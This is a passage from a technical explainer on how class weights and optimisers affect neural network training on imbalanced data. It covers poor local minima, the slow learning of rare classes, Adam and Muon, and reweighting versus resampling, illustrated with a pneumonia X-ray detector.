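A poor minimum matters only if training reaches it. Brutzkus and colleagues work out one case exactly. The dataset has d examples, each with a single non-zero feature that no other example shares. The network has k units that can raise the score and k that can lower it, all randomly initialized. Suppose all the examples are positive. Each raising unit is inactive on a given example with probability one half, so all k are inactive on it with probability 1/2^k. If this happens for even one example, SGD can never correct it.

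With 1,000 examples and 7 raising units, the expected number of examples that start with no usable raising unit is 1,000/128, or about 8, and training fails with a probability above 99 percent. With 18 raising units, the expected number is 0.004, and training succeeds with a probability above 99 percent. The smaller network has 14,000 trainable parameters, and a suitable setting of them would fit the data perfectly, so having enough parameters to fit the data does not by itself prevent failure. Adding raising units helps here because it makes every example more likely to start with at least one usable unit.

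Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent gets trapped in a less artificial problem. A fixed "teacher" network generates a number for each random input, and a "student" network of the same form learns to reproduce it under squared loss. A perfect student exists, so the lowest loss is zero. The loss is an average over the whole population of inputs, so estimation error plays no part. For each combination of sizes they ran descent from 1,000 random starts, and they used exact computer arithmetic to confirm that the stopping points lay next to true local minima. The share of runs that ended in a trap was:

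| Hidden units in the teacher | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none found |

Although many runs failed, they ended at non-global minima with low loss. When the teacher and student each had 20 units, 94 percent of runs failed, and the average loss at these minima was 0.033. The best constant output would have a loss of about 3.4, so a student at one of these minima still accounts for roughly 99 percent of the variation in the teacher's output, whereas a network with a dead layer accounts for none of it. Counting non-global minima is therefore a poor way to judge how much harm they do.

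Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe these poor local minima by tracking how closely each student unit lines up with each teacher unit in the same kind of teacher-student setup. At such a minimum, some student units point away from the teacher units they should copy. The other units adjust to cancel the resulting error, which removes the gradient that would otherwise turn the wrong units around.

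For a teacher with 17 units, 13 percent of runs reached the global minimum when the student had 17 units, 59 percent when it had 18, and 99.6 percent when it had 19. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the 19-unit student reached it in only 77.5 percent of runs with plain gradient descent, and in 99.5 percent when training also adjusted the output coefficients. We can therefore be more confident that a second extra unit helps than about how much it helps.

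Adding width removes some poor local minima but not others. In the student with 17 units, 27.5 percent of runs ended with exactly one unit pointing the wrong way. Adding one unit reduced this share to zero, but the share ending with four such units rose from 7.6 to 9.0 percent. Huang and colleagues also show that SGD on fresh examples follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent when its steps are small enough, so the same minima attract both.

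These rates are for squared loss, random Gaussian inputs and a teacher network of known size, so they don't carry over numerically to a cost-weighted classifier. Nobody knows the minimum number of units a pneumonia detector needs, so "two more than necessary" can't be used to choose its width.

A network whose loss stays high for a long time may not be at a poor local minimum. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained a nine-parameter network on the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For about 70,000 passes through the data, the output stayed near 0.5, the best constant prediction, for all four input pairs. Then the network solved the problem. If the run had ended after 50,000 passes, the network would have looked trapped, although it was only on a slow stretch. In another experiment, they trained only two of the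 parameters and kept the other seven fixed, and some runs stayed at a high loss for millions of passes. This does not show that the full network has a minimum there, since changing one of the seven fixed parameters might have lowered the loss.

Yu and Morozov (2026) studied a more realistic setting in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*. They trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits, three of them as classifiers with cross-entropy. They trained each network from 75 random initializations with SGD and 75 with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and kept the 48 runs of each kind with the lowest training loss. The quasi-Newton runs reached considerably lower minima of the training loss, so SGD had stopped well above the lowest attainable value.

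However, the deeper minima were worse on new images. The two methods performed about equally well when Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its best point on the test images, but further quasi-Newton training sharply increased the classifiers' test loss. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, SGD left more optimisation error, but removing it did not bring the classifier closer to the population optimum. This is a good reason not to judge a weighted classifier by its training loss alone. The experiment also does not establish whether SGD had stopped at a local minimum or was still making slow progress.

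### Why wide networks usually fit their training data

Poor minima exist at every width, yet large networks routinely reach a training loss close to zero. One line of proof looks only at the output coefficients. For each training example, let h be the list of outputs from the last hidden layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output coefficients is proportional to

Σ class weight × (p − y) × h,

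summed over the examples. Suppose that the layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and that no example's list is a combination of the others. The sum can then be zero only if p − y is zero for every example. With cross-entropy this never quite happens at finite parameter values, so descent never gets stuck and the loss can keep falling towards zero.

This becomes a proof that descent succeeds only if the hidden lists stay independent while training changes them. Such proofs usually assume random starting values, small steps and a network so wide that its hidden outputs barely change during training. They also assume that no two inputs are the same. The example of the 200 patients violates this assumption because it has only two distinct inputs. Ill and healthy people share each input, so no network of any width can reach zero loss on the example.

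The required width is unrealistic for large datasets. By this argument, a network trained on CheXNet's 99,000 X-rays would need a layer of at least 99,000 units. Yun and colleagues point out that many of the positive results depend on a width that grows with the number of data points. They also explain why these results do not contradict their own. When all units are active on all examples, the hidden lists are linear functions of the inputs, so extra units add no independent information and the poor minimum remains at any width. Wide networks avoid it because random starting values are unlikely to make every unit active on every example.

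The other main approach lets the number of units grow without limit. The network's output is then an average over a distribution of units. This average is linear in the distribution, though not in any single unit's coefficients, so a convex loss is also convex in the distribution. Under suitable conditions, including starting values that cover all directions, descent reaches the global minimum. Huang and colleagues note that such proofs give little guidance on how wide a real network has to be.

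Both arguments hold for any positive class weights. They show why a wide network trained with a weighted loss can fit its training data, but they do not establish whether its decisions for new patients are optimal given the misclassification costs.

### A network that ignores its input

The best constant output deserves a closer look, because it is where a ReLU network ends up if a whole layer dies. Suppose that 5 percent of patients have pneumonia and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The network gives every patient the same probability, so its best output under the weighted loss is the same as for a single patient with a true risk of 5 percent, about 0.84. Without weights it is 0.05. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to each gives:

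| | Unweighted loss | Loss weighted 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant output | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Decision for every patient | clear | flag |
| Expected cost per patient | 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

The weights have reduced the expected cost by 81 percent, even though the classifier has learned nothing about any individual patient. It flags every patient, which is the right policy at these costs if all patients must be treated alike. Ex-post weighting would produce the same policy, since the unweighted output of 0.05 is above the decision threshold of 0.01.

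A low total cost is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise disease. When a missed pneumonia costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, flagging everybody has an expected cost of 0.95 per patient, which is a demanding baseline. A classifier that detects 80 percent of pneumonias and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy patients has learned a good deal by most standards, yet its expected cost is higher, at 0.05 × 0.2 × 99 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 1.09 per patient. If it instead detects 90 percent and raises false alarms for 20 percent, the cost falls to about 0.69.

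The training loss can mislead in the same way. A network that starts by predicting 0.5 for every patient has a weighted cross-entropy of 4.09 per patient, and this falls to 2.60 if it learns only the best constant prediction. The loss curve would drop by more than a third and then level off, much as it does in successful training.

The constant decision also depends on how common the disease is. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the best constant output is exactly 0.5. At any lower prevalence, it is below 0.5 and the weighted network classifies every patient as healthy. If 0.5 percent of patients have pneumonia, the network outputs 0.33 and misses every case, at an expected cost of 0.495 per patient. This is the best policy for a classifier that cannot tell patients apart, but it would probably surprise a hospital that chose a weight of 99 to avoid missed cases.

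### How class weights might change the picture

None of the experiments above varied the class weights, so we can only infer how the weights affect the number of poor minima and how often training reaches them. Some of this follows directly from the formulas. When all the hidden units are inactive on every example, changing the cost ratio changes the best constant and its loss, but no positive weights can reactivate the units.

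Weights could well affect how training reaches a minimum. Suppose a unit has an output coefficient of −1, so that it lowers the predicted risk when active. The batch contains one patient, who is ill and has a predicted risk of 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient step lowers the unit's bias by 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, without weights, and by 4.95 with a weight of 99. If the unit's sum was around 2 for most patients, the unweighted step has little effect, while the weighted step can switch the unit off for all of them at once. Dividing all the weights by a common factor or reducing the step size would reduce this risk. Such large steps can also move the parameters out of a good minimum, which is a problem of stability rather than of poor minima.

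The closest experimental evidence concerns class proportions. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) reports on a ten-class network with ReLUs on its output layer. Each output has to respond to one class and output zero for the other nine, so 90 percent of the examples push it towards zero. On average, a third of the output units became permanently inactive, and accuracy was only 47 percent, with a spread of 12 points between runs. The paper attributes the collapse to this 90 to 10 imbalance, which drove the sums entering the ReLUs negative even for the class the unit was supposed to detect.

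Since the loss depends only on the product of class frequency and class weight, weights should either relieve such an imbalance or create one, depending on their size. At 5 percent prevalence, a weight of 19 on pneumonia gives both classes an equal share of the total weight. A weight of 99 gives pneumonia 84 percent, an imbalance nearly as large as the ten-class network's but in the opposite direction. Ordinary classifiers are less fragile than that network because they do not put a ReLU on the output. Training the same classifier at several cost ratios, from the same starting values, and counting the dead units would show whether the effect matters in practice.

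## Slow learning of the rare or costly class

A network can also miss the optimum because it learns one of the classes so slowly that the engineer ends training first. The loss is still falling slowly at that point, so the network has not reached a local minimum. With an unweighted loss, the slow class is usually the rare one, because the common class supplies most of the gradient.

### The first steps of training

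For example, a network might train on 1,000 chest X-rays, 10 of which show pneumonia, and start by predicting a risk of 0.5 for every patient. The gradient of the unweighted loss with respect to the constant c in the network's score is the average of p − y. The healthy patients contribute 990 × 0.5 = 495 to the sum and the ill patients contribute −5, so gradient descent lowers c, which lowers every patient's predicted risk. The two contributions cancel only when the prediction reaches 0.01, the share of patients who are ill. By then the average loss has fallen by 92 percent, from 0.69 to 0.056, even though the network still predicts the same risk for every patient and the loss on each ill patient has risen from 0.69 to 4.6.

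*A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) named this early deterioration the "minority initial drop". *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives an exact solution for linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. These networks first learn the best constant output, which biases their early predictions towards the common class.

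Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained small networks on 30 imbalanced datasets and tracked each class separately. On most of the datasets, recall on the rare class (the share of its cases that the network identifies) fell to zero in the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, while the networks correctly classified at least 99 percent of the common class within three epochs. Recall on the rare class then recovered, and by the end of training the networks fitted both classes almost perfectly. On three balanced datasets of iris flower measurements, the networks learned both classes at about the same pace.

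The exceptions suggest that the class ratio alone does not determine the delay. In one dataset of computer-network attacks, the common class was 110 times as large as the rare one, but the two were so well separated that the network learned them equally fast. A protein dataset with a similar ratio also showed no early collapse, probably because it contained more than 1,290 rare examples, though the network still learned those more slowly. The collapse did occur in a dataset with a ratio of only 36 to 1, which had just 7 rare examples out of 281.

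Mustapha and colleagues found much lower recall on new examples of the rare class than on the training examples, and they attribute this gap to the order of learning. The experiment does not establish that cause, because estimation error from seven examples could make a network generalise badly even if it learned both classes at the same pace.

Zero recall at a cutoff of 0.5 is also less informative than it appears when errors have unequal costs. Ex-post weighting can make the early collapse produce false alarms instead of missed cases, as it can for a network that ignores its input.

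Class weights can cause a short training run to fit the common, lower-weighted class poorly instead of the rare one. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and a prevalence of 5 percent, the early steps raise every patient's predicted risk towards 0.84, the best constant output, and the loss on the healthy patients rises.

### Two solutions that lie close together

Once the network fits the common class, little gradient remains. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this stage by splitting the loss into two parts,

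L = L₁ + L₀,

where L₁ adds up the loss on the majority's examples, L₀ adds up the loss on the minority's, and both sums are divided by the total number of examples. The minority can be a class or any other small group. If it makes up 3 percent of the data, L₀ typically starts at about 3 percent of the total.

Their main theorem compares the stationary points of L with those of L₁, which take no account of the minority. Let τ be an upper bound on the slope and curvature of L₀, and let m be a lower bound on how strongly L₁ curves, upwards or downwards, in every direction near its stationary points. If τ is small enough compared with m, the stationary points come in pairs, one from each loss, and the distance between the two members of a pair is at most

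4τ/m.

Both points in a pair also have the same number of directions in which the loss curves downwards. Each minimum of the full loss therefore lies close to a minimum of the loss computed without the minority class.

Bachoc and colleagues then define the majority-training zone as the set of parameter values where the gradients of L and L₁ point less than 90 degrees apart. Inside it, a small step down the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. Under the conditions of the theorem, and away from the edge of the region it covers, the zone includes everything except small neighbourhoods of radius at most 2τ/m around L₁'s stationary points. Outside the zone, a small step cannot raise the minority's loss. So training from a random start usually begins by improving the fit to the majority, whether or not the fit to the minority improves.

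Their one-parameter example makes the geometry easier to see. Let

L₁ = x²/2 and L₀ = r(x − 1)²/2,

where r is the relative size of the minority, here 0.01. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0, the minority's at x = 1, and the full loss at x = r/(1 + r), or 0.0099. Lowering the full loss raises the majority's loss only between 0 and 0.0099. Starting from x = 0.5, descent moves left, away from the minority's optimum, and the minority's loss rises at every step.

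Starting from x = −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent reaches x = 0 after about 525 steps, which lower the loss from 2.045 to 0.005. Closing 99 percent of the remaining distance takes about 450 more steps, which lower the loss by only 0.00005. An engineer watching the total loss would see a flat line and stop training.

In this example, stopping early does little harm, because the minority's loss at the full minimum is still 98 percent of its value at x = 0. It stays that high because both groups share one parameter and the unweighted optimum mostly fits the larger group. A weight of 99 on the minority raises r to 0.99 and moves the minimum to 0.50, where the minority's unweighted loss is 75 percent lower than at x = 0. A short distance between the two solutions can therefore mean that the full optimum also fits the minority poorly. It can also mean that a small change in the parameters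 changes the predictions a lot, which is possible in a network with millions of parameters.

Bachoc and colleagues measured the distance between the majority-loss and full-loss solutions in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million parameters. They trained it to tell cars from trucks, after removing most of the car pictures so that cars made up about 3 percent of the data. They first used the majority's loss alone, then switched to the full loss and counted the epochs until an epoch removed less than 1 percent of the remaining distance to the final solution. This took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, although the two solutions differed by only 0.6 percent of the length of the parameter vector.

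The figure of 469 epochs comes from a deliberately unlucky start, since ordinary training does not begin at a solution for one class. In a separate comparison on the same task, a run that started from the majority's solution needed 600 epochs to classify 99 percent of the cars correctly, while a run from random parameters needed 140. A third run, which stopped once overall accuracy passed 99 percent, ended after 100 epochs with a much higher loss on the cars. With a realistic start, classifying 99 percent of the cars correctly therefore took 40 percent more training than reaching 99 percent accuracy overall.

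The theorem also applies only loosely to such networks. It requires L₁ to curve in every direction near its stationary points, but a network with more parameters than it needs has many directions in which the loss hardly changes, and its cross-entropy may have no minimum. A small penalty on the parameters would solve both problems, but m would then be about as small as the penalty, and the theorem would cover only minorities whose effect on the loss is even smaller. The proven lower bound on the time from one solution to the other also does not grow as the minority shrinks. The theory explains why the two solutions can be so close together, but the evidence for long delays comes mainly from the experiments.

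### How large the delay is

In further tests, Bachoc and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each, and cut one class down. They recorded when overall training accuracy reached 90 percent and how much longer the reduced class took to reach the same level. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, the results were:

| Pictures left in the reduced class | Extra training needed |
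|---|---|
| 50 | 292% |
| 500 | 164% |
| 1,500 | 113% |
| 4,000 | 0% |

When the reduced class had 50 pictures, accuracy on it stayed close to zero for about 60 epochs. Larger networks generally had shorter delays. ResNet-101, with 42 million parameters, took 145 percent more training, while a version of MobileNetV2 with about half a million parameters took 450 percent more.

These percentages depend on the accuracy target and the task. When the target was 99 percent accuracy instead of 90, ResNet-18's extra training with 50 pictures fell from 292 to 61 percent, because overall accuracy took much longer to reach 99 percent. The delay was 45 percent on satellite images in which 3 percent had a bluish tint, and 416 percent on census data in which high-income women made up 3 percent.

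Class weights act on labels. In the census example, the network predicts income, so a larger weight on high earners would also raise the influence of high-earning men, who are not in the group the network learns slowly.

### How class weights change the order of learning

If a network learns a class slowly because that class contributes only a small share of the gradient, giving its loss a larger weight should speed up learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, calculate the speedup in a simplified model of a network.

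The model keeps only the last layer, with coefficients W, and treats each example's inputs to that layer as free parameters, collected in a matrix H. This stands in for a network large enough to give every example whatever internal representation lowers the loss. Training fits the scores, WH, to a label matrix Z under squared loss. Z has a row for each class and a column for each example. Each entry is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, minus the average of its column.

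Any such matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use four classes, two common and two rare, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one. Z then contains three patterns, one for each distinction that the network has to learn: common class from common class, common from rare, and rare from rare. If each rare class has one example, the singular values are

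√R, √((R + 1)/2) and 1.

The first value can be checked directly. The pattern that separates the two common classes has entry 1/√2 for each of the R examples in one class and −1/√2 for each of the R examples in the other. The squares add up to R, so the pattern's length is √R. The same calculation for the two rare classes gives a length of 1.

To see how long a pattern takes to learn, let s be the amount of it that the model's scores contain. Since s is the product of a part in W and a part in H, and both parts start out equal and grow together, gradient descent with very small steps gives

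ds/dt = 2s(σ − s),

where σ is the pattern's singular value. At first s is tiny, so σ − s is close to σ and s grows like e^(2σt). If s starts at s₀, it takes a time of roughly

log(σ/s₀)/(2σ)

to approach σ. When the starting value is very small, the logarithm is nearly the same for every pattern, and the learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value. Weak patterns stay near zero for a long time and then appear quite suddenly.

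A class weight w on both classes in a pattern multiplies the right-hand side by w, so the learning time becomes proportional to 1/(wσ). The rare pair has a singular value √R times smaller than the common pair, and a weight √R times larger makes up for it exactly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore set the weights in proportion to one over the square root of class frequency. For R = 10, their formulas give these relative learning times:

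| Distinction | Singular value | Time without weights | Time with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two common classes | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between the two rare classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, and this ratio grows without limit as the imbalance increases. The square-root weights keep the ratio to at most about 1.41.

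They also trained a small image network on MNIST handwritten digits, with 100 pictures in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it had improved more evenly across all four classes by step 70. The theory correctly predicts the order for the unweighted network, but it predicts that the network will separate common from rare at 43 percent of the total time, and in the experiment this happened at 82 percent.

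The experiment used cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and weights proportional to inverse class frequency, without the square root. By the formula, the network should then learn the rare pair √10 times (about three times) sooner than the common pair. The choice of digits also mattered. When the rare digits were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start. Weighting sped up learning of the rare classes in every configuration Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried, which is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

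Weights that express costs need not equal √R. If R is 100 and a mistake on a rare class costs 99 times as much as one on a common class, the model learns to distinguish the rare classes from each other about ten times sooner than the common ones. A short run would end before the model had finished learning to distinguish the common classes.

For a two-class problem such as pneumonia detection, the label matrix contains only one pattern, so the model predicts no delay between the classes even when the loss is unweighted. Real networks do show a delay, because the examples share parameters such as the constant c, which the model leaves out. The singular-value account is therefore most useful when there are several rare classes to tell apart.

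### When to stop training

To prevent overfitting, engineers often use early stopping, which means ending a training run when performance on held-out examples stops improving. This also favours whatever the network learns first, which is the common class when the loss is unweighted and the stopping criterion is overall accuracy. If 3 percent of the examples belong to the rare class, overall accuracy can reach 99 percent while a third of those examples are still misclassified.

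Class weights help most when a network learns the rare class slowly. They make the network learn that class earlier, so a run that stops early has still learned it. If training continues, an unweighted network with enough parameters eventually fits the rare examples too, and the advantage of the weights fades. In the model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, weighted and unweighted training end with identical scores.

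Bachoc and colleagues instead recommend longer training and larger networks. This reliably improves the fit to the rare group's training examples, but not necessarily the predictions for new ones. When they added trees to XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees, its accuracy on high-income women in the census training set rose from 55 to 85 percent. On new data it rose from 53 to 60 percent early on and then stayed there, so most of the extra training only helped the program memorise the rare group's training examples. Overall accuracy on new data declined slightly.

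The stopping criterion should therefore reflect the costs, for example by using the cost-weighted loss on held-out patients. When the costly class is rare, however, this loss can depend heavily on a few patients. Among 1,000 held-out patients with 10 cases of pneumonia, one missed case at a cost ratio of 99 to 1 adds as much to the loss as false alarms for 99 of the 990 healthy patients. A single unusual X-ray could then determine when training ends, so the held-out set needs many more ill patients than it would if the criterion were accuracy.

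### Rare words and the Adam optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how fast a network learns a rare class. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Each possible word is a class, and most words are rare. Engineers had long known that SGD trains these models badly and that Adam trains them well. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients.

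In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced much of Adam's advantage over SGD to rare words. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 and sorted words into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

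The same effect appeared with images when about 10,000 new classes were added to the ten MNIST digits. Each new class consisted of five existing pictures with a barcode in one corner, and together these classes made up half the data. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the new classes. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so the random choice of batches was not the cause.

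A simple example shows why gradient descent learns a rare class slowly. Suppose each class has its own parameter u and a loss of u²/2, multiplied by the class's frequency f. With step size η, each step of gradient descent multiplies u by (1 − ηf). If the two classes have frequencies of 99 and 1 percent and the step size is 1, the common class's parameter covers 99 percent of the distance to its optimum in one step, while the rare class's parameter still has 37 percent of its distance left after 100 steps. Increasing the step size cannot solve the problem, because the common class's parameter diverges at step sizes above about 2. Multiplying the rare class's loss by 99 does solve it, because weight times frequency is then 0.99 for both classes and they learn at the same rate.

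Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient. A class's frequency f changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so it does not affect how fast sign descent learns the class. For cross-entropy with a separate input for each class, Kunstner and colleagues prove that a class's loss falls in proportion to 1/(ft) under gradient descent, where t is the training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at the same rate for every class. A class with a frequency of 1 percent therefore takes ten times as long to reach a given loss as one with 10 percent under gradient descent, but the same time under sign descent.

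By the same argument, a class weight does not affect the speed of sign descent in this simple problem, because it too changes only the gradient's size. Weights would therefore be less useful with Adam if the same were true of real networks, but there the classes share most of their parameters, and the weights help determine which class's gradient decides the sign. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's MNIST experiment, which used Adam, the weights still made a clear difference.

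Kunstner and colleagues also found that giving rare words more weight improved SGD's results, which supports their explanation. They point out that imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. If the examples have almost nothing in common, gradient descent learns each one independently and fits all classes quickly. This case is similar to the well-separated dataset of Mustapha and colleagues.

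### SGD, AdamW and Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser for a network's coefficient matrices. It treats the gradient matrix as a sum of patterns, as in the singular-value analysis above, and makes them roughly equal in strength before each step. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that an idealised form of Muon learns all the main patterns in the data at comparable rates, whereas gradient descent learns the strongest first.

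Several experiments support this. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), small language models trained on children's stories improved faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam, on both rare and frequent words. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon had nearly finished learning rare facts after 5,000 steps, while Adam still showed a gap between frequent and rare ones. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that, in a two-layer network trained on imbalanced MNIST digits, uneven learning of the groups held back gradient descent but not Muon without momentum (the running average of past gradients that most optimisers use).

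*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that covers all three optimisers. The theory assumes that the engineer knows the minority's amplitude ψ (roughly its share of the data times the curvature of its loss) but not which examples belong to it. It bounds the time until training enters a "minority aware zone", where the next step would improve the fit to at least one possible minority of that amplitude while worsening the fit to the majority.

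The bound follows from how fast the loss must fall before that point. Outside the zone, the gradient is at least ψD long, where D is a fixed constant. Gradient descent moves at a speed equal to the gradient's length, so the loss falls at a rate of at least (ψD)². Sign descent and idealised Muon move at a speed that does not shrink with the gradient, so the loss falls at a rate of at least ψD. Dividing the initial excess loss by these rates gives a maximum delay proportional to 1/ψ² for gradient descent and 1/ψ for the other two. When the minority's amplitude shrinks tenfold, the first bound grows a hundredfold and the second tenfold.

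Lezane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one method is faster, so they measured the delays of gradient descent and sign descent in linear regressions. If the bounds described the actual delays, the ratio between the two delays would grow in proportion to 1/ψ. In data on superconductors, it grew as (1/ψ)^0.90, close to the prediction. In data on the release years of songs, the exponent was only 0.37.

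They also trained networks and averaged the accuracy over the whole run or its early part. In the image test, cars were the rare class. In the forest test, the network had to distinguish lodgepole pine from other trees. The rare group was aspen, one of those other trees, which made up 1.6 percent of the data.

| Task and optimiser | Accuracy on the rare group | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
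| Images, SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| Images, AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Images, Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| Forest, SGD | 51.4% | 88.3% |
| Forest, AdamW | 63.9% | 91.0% |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Both AdamW and Muon helped the rare group more than they helped the rest. The image figures cover only the first 30 iterations, and after the 40th both groups were at 99 percent, so the advantage there was speed. The forest result is of more practical interest because the labels do not identify aspen, so no class weight could single it out.

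When a small language model was trained with SGD, its loss on the rarest 5 percent of words rose throughout the run. With AdamW and Muon, this loss rose at first and then fell. After 2,000 steps, the model trained with Muon predicted rare words better than a fully trained reference model but common words worse, so equalising the patterns can also worsen predictions for the majority.

The theory leaves out momentum and random batches. It also measures time continuously, and a unit of that time takes more training steps when the step size is smaller. Step sizes varied by a factor of about 20 for image models and about 700 for language models in the published work that Lezane and colleagues surveyed, so a bound that is ten times shorter in continuous time need not mean fewer steps. Entering the zone also guarantees progress only for some possible minority, which may not be the one the user cares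 about.

Earlier results from Bachoc and colleagues make it doubtful that AdamW removes the delay. They repeated their CIFAR-10 test with it, again with 50 pictures in the reduced class, and measured the extra training that class needed to reach 90 percent accuracy:

| Network | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 450% | 326% |
| VGG11 | 291% | 401% |
| ResNet-18 | 292% | 465% |
| ResNet-50 | 157% | 369% |
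| ResNet-101 | 145% | 220% |

The relative delay grew in four of the five networks. This is compatible with the newer figures because AdamW often reached the overall target sooner. Suppose SGD needs 15 epochs to reach the overall target and AdamW needs 5. With the ResNet-18 percentages, the network would learn the rare class after 59 epochs with SGD and 28 with AdamW. Switching to AdamW would therefore help an engineer who trains for a fixed number of epochs. An engineer who stops once overall accuracy is good enough would still get a network that has not learned the rare class. Mustapha and colleagues used Adam, and recall on the rare class still fell to zero on most of their datasets.

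Changing the optimiser, unlike adding class weights, does not change the loss or the predictions that minimise it. An engineer who plans to apply the costs after training can therefore use AdamW or Muon to learn the rare class faster and keep the same decision threshold.

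## How large weights destabilise stochastic gradient descent

Multiplying the loss on ill patients (reweighting) and drawing them more often (resampling) can produce the same average loss, in which case gradient descent on the whole training set takes the same path with either. Stochastic gradient descent takes different paths because each step depends on which patients are in the batch. Ill patients rarely appear in a batch under reweighting, but each one causes a very large step, whereas under resampling they appear often and cause steps of ordinary size.

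### Two variances for one loss

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, compare the two methods for data with two groups. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares that the groups should have in the average loss, and f₁ and f₂ their shares in the training data. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a/f for its group, and resampling draws from the groups with probabilities a₁ and a₂. For a model with one parameter, write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of the two groups' losses and G = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ for the gradient of the average loss. The gradient from a single random example equals G on average with either method, but its variance differs:

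| Method | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Resampling | a₁g₁² + a₂g₂² − G² |
| Reweighting | (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂² − G² |

Reweighting multiplies each group's term by the group's weight, a/f, so a group with a weight of 6 adds six times as much to the variance as it would with resampling.

An and colleagues were considering biased samples, such as a survey that reached too few people from one group, but their formulas also apply to misclassification costs. A class's intended share is then its frequency times its class weight, divided by the sum of these products for both classes. If 5 percent of patients are ill and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ill patients' intended share is 84 percent. Dividing the class weights of 99 and 1 by their average over all patients, 5.9, gives each ill patient a weight of 16.8 and each healthy patient a weight of 0.17.

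### A minimum that SGD leaves

A simple example with one parameter θ and two minima shows the effect on training. The loss of group 1 is ((θ + 1)² − 1)/2 when θ is zero or negative, and zero otherwise. The loss of group 2 is ((θ − 1)² − 1)/2 when θ is positive, and zero otherwise. With intended shares of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, the average loss is −0.2 at θ = −1 and −0.3 at θ = 1, so θ = 1 is the global minimum. The training data contain 90 percent group 1 and 10 percent group 2, so the weights are 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and 0.6/0.1 = 6. A dataset with 10 percent ill patients and a cost ratio of 13.5 to 1 would have the same weights.

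An and colleagues call a minimum stochastically stable if the expected squared distance from it does not grow. Near θ = 1, each step with step size η multiplies this expected squared distance by

- (1 − ηa₂)² + η²a₁a₂ with resampling
- (1 − ηa₂)² + η²f₁f₂(a₂/f₂)² with reweighting.

The squared bracket is the effect of the average gradient, and the other term is the effect of the noise. Near θ = −1, a₁/f₁ replaces a₂/f₂ and a₁ replaces a₂ in the bracket. A step size of 0.5 gives:

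| | Resampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum, θ = 1 | 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55 | 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30 |
| Inferior minimum, θ = −1 | 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 | 0.64 + 0.004 = 0.64 |

A value above 1 means that the minimum is unstable. With reweighting, SGD therefore leaves the right answer and stays at the wrong one.

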